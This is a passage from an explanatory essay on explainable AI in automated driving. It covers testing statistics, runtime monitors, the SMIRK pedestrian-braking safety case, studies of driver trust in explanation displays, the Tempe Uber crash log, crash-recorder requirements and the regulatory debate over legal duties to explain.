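With no failures in 300 scenes, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a car that meets ten red lights a day could run one every ten days. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 scenes without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them is a failure.

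The scenes also have to be independent. If the 300 scenes came from only 30 drives, and the planner always passed or failed all the scenes in a drive, she would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 10%. Different versions of one junction don't count as separate scenes either, because they are so alike, although that similarity makes them useful for finding a cause.

The limit also applies only to scenes like the ones she sampled. If she found no failures in a simulator with dry roads and clean cameras, she would still know little about the risk of failure on a wet night.

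The explanation makes the engineer more likely to find the fault, but it doesn't change any of this arithmetic. Suppose that another driver runs the light ahead of the car on 1 approach in 2,000, and that the planner then follows 41 times in 300, as in the invented results. In 300 approaches chosen at random, she would have about a 2% chance of seeing even one such failure. In 300 scenes built around the suspected condition, she saw 41. Those 41 failures are enough to show that the planner needs repair, but to estimate the failure rate on the road she would also need to know how often other drivers run lights.

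### Monitors that run in the car

Some triggering conditions will escape every test, so developers also want the car to notice trouble while it drives. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that uses heat maps. Before the car is on the road, developers compute a typical occlusion map for each kind of sign. While driving, the monitor computes a map $m$ for the sign in view and compares it with the typical map $\bar{m}_c$ for the class $c$ that the network has reported. It can raise an alarm when

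$$\lVert m - \bar{m}_c \rVert_2 > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. If the network reports a stop sign but responded mainly to a sticker in one corner, the map will look unusual. The map needn't be a good explanation for this to work. It only has to look different when the network is about to be wrong.

Another monitor in the review runs a second network with a layer of named concepts and compares its output with the original object detector's. A disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong but doesn't show which one. Schwalbe and colleagues' rule that an arm should belong to a person is similar, but it uses concepts from inside the detector.

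A monitor can also compare activations directly with patterns that developers recorded from ordinary scenes, and raise an alarm when a new scene produces a pattern far from all of them. This is a reasonable test for unfamiliar scenes, but shortcuts often operate in familiar ones. When the faulty planner at the junction stops behind a stationary car at a red light, its activations match those from training, so the monitor raises no alarm. It may not raise one when the lane is empty either, because an empty lane may not be unusual enough to trigger it.

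Each of these monitors can be described by the share of failures it detects and the share of safe moments at which it raises a false alarm. Because failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. For example, a monitor might check a planner every second, detect 90% of its dangerous mistakes and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe seconds. If the planner makes one such mistake in ten hours, the monitor will raise about 360 false alarms in that time and at most one true one. A car can't brake hard 36 times an hour, so the developer has to raise the alarm threshold and miss more failures, or use the alarm to trigger a gentler response, such as slowing down slightly or saving the recording for an engineer.

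Speed is the other constraint, because an occlusion map requires running the network many times for each image. Kuznietsov and colleagues call the trade-off between computation and performance a huge challenge for monitors. Their September 2023 search also found no interpretable monitors for end-to-end models, which have the fewest parts that a person can read and check.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

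Car makers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues built a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK largely so that they could publish one. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road with one pedestrian at a time. A radar module identifies an object that the car will reach within four seconds, and a neural network then uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. The safety case follows AMLAS from beginning to end, and anyone can download it with the software.

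SMIRK's safety case does not use explanations of the network. Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs". They chose a simple accuracy measure over more elaborate ones so that an assessor could follow the argument. This makes the evidence easier to read but doesn't make the network any less opaque.

SMIRK does have a monitor. It is an autoencoder, but not a sparse one. It compresses the part of the image around a detected object to about 3% of its size and tries to rebuild it. It can rebuild pictures like those in its training data fairly well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK then refuses to brake for it. The purpose is to prevent sudden braking for things that aren't people. These are the results on the data that the developers had kept back for verification:

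| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone fails the limit on false detections, but SMIRK meets every limit in the table when the monitor is added. However, the monitor makes SMIRK miss nearly 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 of the 330 false detections (93%) and only 1.8% of the correct ones. Because correct detections were far more common, that 1.8% came to 2,762 images, so the monitor removed nine correct detections for every false one. Some of the "false" detections were real children whose position the network had marked inaccurately, and Borg and colleagues point out that braking for them would have been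 right.

The losses were uneven across the three figures in the verification data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. With the monitor on, the number of images in which SMIRK missed the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87, while the number in which it missed the worker rose from 54 to 2,600. Nearly all of those 2,600 images show him within 50 metres, where the published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of images. This doesn't formally break the 7% limit, which applies to the data as a whole. However, Borg and colleagues also checked the limit for children, as the most difficult group, and SMIRK would have failed the same check for the worker. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's poor performance at close range, but not the failures to detect the worker.

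The likely reason is his clothing, since the training data contained only people in casual or business dress. Checking this would have taken little work, because the monitor's error is an average over pixels. An engineer can display the pixels that contributed most and see whether they lie on the worker's clothes. Matching scenes are already available for comparison, since every figure walked through the same 616 scenarios. Road workers are among the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet on a rural road, so this would be a triggering condition worth recording.

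The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and four successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 53%. Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and SMIRK succeeded again, but tests this similar add little independent evidence.

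The number of images also makes the dataset seem larger than it is. The verification data contain over 200,000 images of pedestrians, but these are frames from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures. The effective sample for testing whether SMIRK recognises people in unfamiliar clothes is therefore closer to three than to 200,000.

SMIRK also shows how training in a simulator can lead a network to learn shortcuts. Nothing appears on the simulated road unless the developers put it there, so during training almost anything that stood out was a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found that they had to add images of a cylinder before the network could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. Even then, it mistook some pyramids for people, and the monitor had to reject them. An explanation might have shown what the network was using to recognise a person, but the developers found the problem without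 heat maps, by testing with a few well-chosen objects.

### Do explanations create false assurance?

Critics worry that explanations make a safety case more convincing without making the car safer. An assessor who sees a heat map highlighting a traffic light may stop questioning how the system handles the light. Kuznietsov and colleagues favour explainable AI but share part of this concern. They warn that attention maps, heat maps and Shapley values are not consistent or necessarily correct, and that researchers usually evaluate them superficially. They conclude that these methods do not provide enough evidence for regulators or courts.

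A company also chooses which explanations to show. It can pick the twenty most sensible heat maps from a thousand and give a misleading picture even though each one is genuine. A search that finds no bad features can also mislead, because a sparse autoencoder may miss a bad feature or an engineer may give it a harmless name.

Defenders reply that engineers use explanations to find hazards, not to prove that there are none. Testing the "car ahead" feature wastes some simulator time if the feature is harmless, but otherwise it reveals a fault that random testing would probably have missed. The safety case is based on the tests, so an unfaithful explanation can't introduce a false claim into it.

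This reply is right about the individual finding but doesn't fully answer the critics. Simulator time is limited, and a team that spends it on the hazards its tools reveal will spend less on the others. A record of ten faults found and repaired also looks like evidence that few remain, when it may only mean that the tools are good at finding that kind of fault. The SMIRK team left out the construction worker even though it had a detailed error log.

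Assessors can guard against some of this by accepting an explanation as a reason to add a test but not as a reason to leave one out. They can also ask to see every suspicion the engineers followed up, including those that came to nothing, and the faults the team found by other means. If the explanation tools had already indicated most of those faults, the assessor has some reason to trust the tools when they indicate no fault elsewhere.

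## Explanations for supervising drivers, crash investigators and regulators

A safety assessor can spend months on a planner before the car carries customers, but a supervising driver has only seconds to understand an explanation. Investigators work after a crash, and what they can find out depends largely on what the car recorded, which regulators partly decide.

### Higher trust and better-placed trust

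Studies of drivers and passengers often ask people how much they trust the car. For safety, it matters more whether their trust is well placed, meaning high in situations that the car can handle and low in those it can't. Suppose a car can handle nine in ten of the situations it meets, and researchers ask drivers in each one whether they would leave the driving to it. (The numbers are invented.)

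| Display | Would leave it to the car when it can cope | Would leave it to the car when it can't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reassuring | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The reassuring display has the higher average trust, but 80% of the drivers who see it would do nothing when the car needs help, so comparing the displays on average trust alone would lead to choosing the wrong one.

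*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays on passengers in real cars, using mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view. The displays showed what the car had perceived, where its attention was, or both. Showing what the car had perceived improved ratings of trust, safety, usability and situational awareness (knowing what is going on around the car) without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reason for the car's actions.

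Kim and colleagues considered cars that need no supervision. Passengers in these cars aren't expected to prevent a crash, so making them less anxious is a reasonable aim. The same display could be a risk for a supervising driver. On Motional's test track, a driver who saw on the screen that the car had detected the cyclist might well have concluded that the planner would avoid him, although the paths it chose would have hit him.

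Explanations don't always raise trust, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019). *When2Talk* (2026) reports that people trust and understand a car more when it gives reasons than when it only describes its actions. Speech can also raise trust and make the car seem more human, which is worrying in a supervised car because a pleasant voice doesn't improve the driving. Telling people how uncertain the system is seems more promising, since *When2Talk* cites evidence that this helps them judge what the system can do. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that explanations designed around situational awareness raised drivers' trust and helped them assess the car's behaviour accurately. CW-Net's studies test this understanding more directly than trust ratings do, by having people predict what a car would do next.

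### Wrong explanations for good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wrong explanations by showing 232 people short videos of a simulated car. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions: one with an accurate explanation, one that described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and one that got both wrong. Although the car drove identically in all three, the errors made people less comfortable relying on it and lowered their ratings of its driving ability. The effect was larger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

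Whether that reaction is reasonable depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the text calls a cyclist a traffic cone, the car may also be treating the cyclist as a cone when it plans its path, unless a separate captioning model wrote the text. A passenger can't tell whether the car uses a separate captioning model.

The participants could catch these errors because the video contradicted the explanation. They could not have caught the false "Stopping for red light" message at the junction, because the light there is red. A developer who used ratings like these to improve explanations would therefore make them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

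Seeing the same drive three times probably also made the errors more obvious. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A driver on an ordinary journey sees only one version and may also miss errors and believe the system.

### Explanations that come too late

A driver who is reading or playing a game needs time to look up and understand the road. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite a review of 25 studies in which drivers took about 3 seconds on average to react to an urgent request to take over. Regaining stable control took longer, about 40 seconds in another study they cite. In a third, drivers given 5 seconds' notice reacted faster than those given 7, but took over less well.

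Wiehr and colleagues tested warnings in a simulator with 23 people aged 21 to 29, who played a game on a tablet while the car drove. A beep 15 seconds before a construction zone told them to take over. Each person tried the beep alone, with a general warning 15 seconds earlier, with a spoken explanation right afterwards, and with both the warning and the explanation 15 seconds earlier. They preferred advance notice and explanations to the beep alone.

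The drivers' preference doesn't prove that they took over better, but timing probably matters a great deal. The English version of one explanation, about an erratic red car ahead, has 35 words and takes 14 seconds to say at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute. If it starts right after the beep, a driver who listens to the end has about a second left before the construction zone. Starting it 15 seconds earlier lets her hear all of it before the beep.

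Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* found, in a simulator study with 39 participants, that drivers preferred more information but might respond more slowly to hazards when they had it. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that Koo and colleagues found that constant explanations can overload drivers, and that Haspiel and colleagues found that drivers prefer an explanation just before the car acts.

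Kim and colleagues suggest using the estimated probability of danger to decide when to show an explanation. This should suit passengers who feel overwhelmed, but if the car fails to recognise a danger, the display may stay blank until it is too late to help.

### What the Tempe log contained

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs. The system was modular, so the logs contained intermediate outputs that a person could read.

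| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
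| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman in time but failed to predict that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. When the classification stayed the same, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

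By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Because it was too late for that, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and had looked up only about a second before the crash, and no explanation could have helped her in the 0.2 seconds after the alert.

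The car had slowed from 72 to 65 km/h by the time of the alert. The logged plan shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

Investigators can use such records to work out whether the car could have stopped in time. When the system first identified a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact, based on the recorded distances and speeds. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, ignoring any delay before the brakes responded. It could therefore have stopped if the system had predicted the crossing at that moment. Investigators would have to rerun the software with the earlier positions kept to find out whether it would have made that prediction. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes.

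Although the system was modular, its log doesn't show why the perception models confused a woman pushing a bicycle with a vehicle, only that the classification kept changing. The log also isn't enough to explain the whole crash. An investigator who studied only the model would have missed the NTSB's findings that Uber rarely checked what its operators were doing, had removed the second operator from each car, and had an inadequate safety culture.

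### What an end-to-end recorder would have to store

An end-to-end model may produce no log entry such as "bicycle, stationary", so investigators would have to rerun and test the model to do a similar analysis. The recorder therefore has to store enough data to reproduce the original decision.

The input is the largest part of the recording. Seven cameras with 2 million pixels each, recording ten colour images a second, produce about 420 megabytes per second before compression, or 12.6 gigabytes in half a minute. A car could continuously overwrite old images and save the last half-minute when it crashes. Compression would save space, but it changes the images slightly, and the model might respond differently to them. The recorder must also store the ego status, the route command and anything the model had stored from earlier frames.

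Investigators also need the exact model version, including its weights, the surrounding software and the camera calibration. A later version might brake in the same scene and make it look as if the original should have braked too. Even running the same version on a different type of computer can produce small numerical differences, which could change a close decision.

Some models, such as Alpamayo, also sample their trajectories at random. The computer generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed. Suppose investigators rerun a crash 1,000 times without the original seed, and the model brakes in 700 runs. They learn that the model was unreliable in that scene, but they need the seed to reproduce the original run, in which it failed to brake.

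Activations take up little space if the developer chooses carefully which ones to store. A vector of 384 numbers, like the one in the planner from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, needs about 15 kilobytes per second at ten decisions a second. Investigators can usually recompute activations by rerunning the model on the other records, so they mainly use the stored copy to check the rerun. If the recomputed activations and trajectory match the stored ones, the rerun is a good reconstruction. The recorder should also keep the rejected proposals with their scores, and any action by a separate safety system.

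If a rerun matched the original run, an investigator could remove the bicycle from the images of the woman and see whether the planned path changed. The investigator could also probe the activations for a cyclist, but would have to supply that concept. In Tempe, the log already contained the labels, and the software's rules linked them to the predicted path.

Half a minute of data may not always be enough to explain a crash. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, researchers at King's College London are developing a method that works backwards from a failure to the events that caused it. A failure can have an enormous number of possible causes, so their algorithm searches selectively, which they say takes orders of magnitude less computation than a baseline. They note that an object the car detected miles before a crash may have started the chain of events.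 A recorder that keeps only the last seconds would miss it, so developers also need a compact record of the whole trip, such as the car's plans and the objects it detected.

### Recording, safety cases and explanations in law

Regulators can require a company to record data, to submit a safety case or to explain a particular decision. A company can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A record of speed and braking would have shown how fast the Uber car was going but not that it had classified the woman as a vehicle. A safety case describes how the company controls risks in general and may contain nothing about the situation in which a car later crashes.

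In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum approved new rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework based on a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks). The rules cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). They also include data-recording specifications, which the drafters amended shortly before the vote.

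On 30 July, after the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the rules, as draft Regulation 185, to the countries that belong to the underlying agreement. They have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

For crash investigation, the most important detail in any such rule is the list of data the car must store. A list written for modular systems might require the detected objects and their classifications. A car with an end-to-end model could comply by recording the output of a separate object detector, even if its planner did not use those detections. A better rule for such models would require enough data to rerun the decision.

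After the Tempe crash, the NTSB concentrated on what companies should submit before testing. It recommended requiring US developers to give the federal road safety agency a report assessing their own safety, which was voluntary at the time. It also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. These measures might have prevented the crash by exposing Uber's poor supervision, but they would not have required the company to explain a particular decision by the model.

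### Should the law require an explanation?

Supporters of a duty to explain are often thinking about court cases. Grozdanovski (2024) argues that a fair trial over harm caused by AI requires post hoc explanations of how the system works and why it made the harmful decision. Without them, an injured person may be unable to challenge the company's account, because only the company understands the system. This is a strong argument for giving both sides access to the evidence, but a weaker one for having the company write the explanation, since the company has an interest in the outcome.

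A more ambitious proposal is to make explainability a condition of vehicle approval. Explanations affect who can prove fault and who pays, so the law could steer companies towards explainable designs before a crash happens. But explainability is difficult to test. If the rule required only a readable reason, a developer could comply by adding a captioner, and the reason might not match what the vehicle does. In NVIDIA's experiment, rewarding better reasoning on its own produced text that matched the trajectory less often. The rule would therefore have to require evidence that the stated reason affected the decision, such as the result of a paired test.

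It also isn't yet clear what explanations courts would need. Dennis and Schwammberger, in *Explanations for Lawyers*, propose research into which kinds lawyers can use in cases about autonomous systems. A judge deciding whether a car should have stopped may learn more from seeing the scenario rerun with the pedestrian in a different place than from a map of the planner's features.

Opponents of such duties doubt that the explanations would be true. *Don't ask AI to explain itself*, a January 2026 opinion article in Mint, argues that AI models produce answers that sound right, and that reducing a complex computation to a few sentences loses essential information. The article is about AI in general, but the criticism fits driving models like ORION, where the meaning of the written reasons barely affected the model's path. It doesn't apply to the Tempe log, which recorded the intermediate outputs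 that the planner used.

The main alternative is to require measured performance and leave the design to the company. A regulator could set limits on crashes and traffic violations and test every system in the same scenarios. This avoids arguments about what an explanation means, and a company can't pass by writing better explanations. It works well for common errors, such as drifting out of the lane, but poorly for rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without one. Waymo's total of more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025 would not be enough even if none had involved a fatal crash. After a major software update, it is also unclear how many of the old miles still count.

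Performance figures also can't settle a dispute about one crash. A car that is safer than human drivers on average may still have hit a particular pedestrian because of a fault that the company should have found. Lawyers can sometimes prove how an opaque system behaved even when the company has no duty to explain it. The Conversation's *When self-driving cars crash, who’s responsible?* (2022) cites a case about the travel site Trivago, in which technical experts helped to establish how its system behaved. It warns that such work is likely to be expensive and suggests that regulators require companies to document their systems adequately.

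Performance tests and a safety case are more useful for approval than a written reason for each decision the model makes. After a crash, companies would find it harder to give a convincing but false account if they had to preserve the evidence and let independent experts rerun the model. Regulators would also have to decide how long companies must keep each version of a model, since a lawsuit may begin years after a crash.
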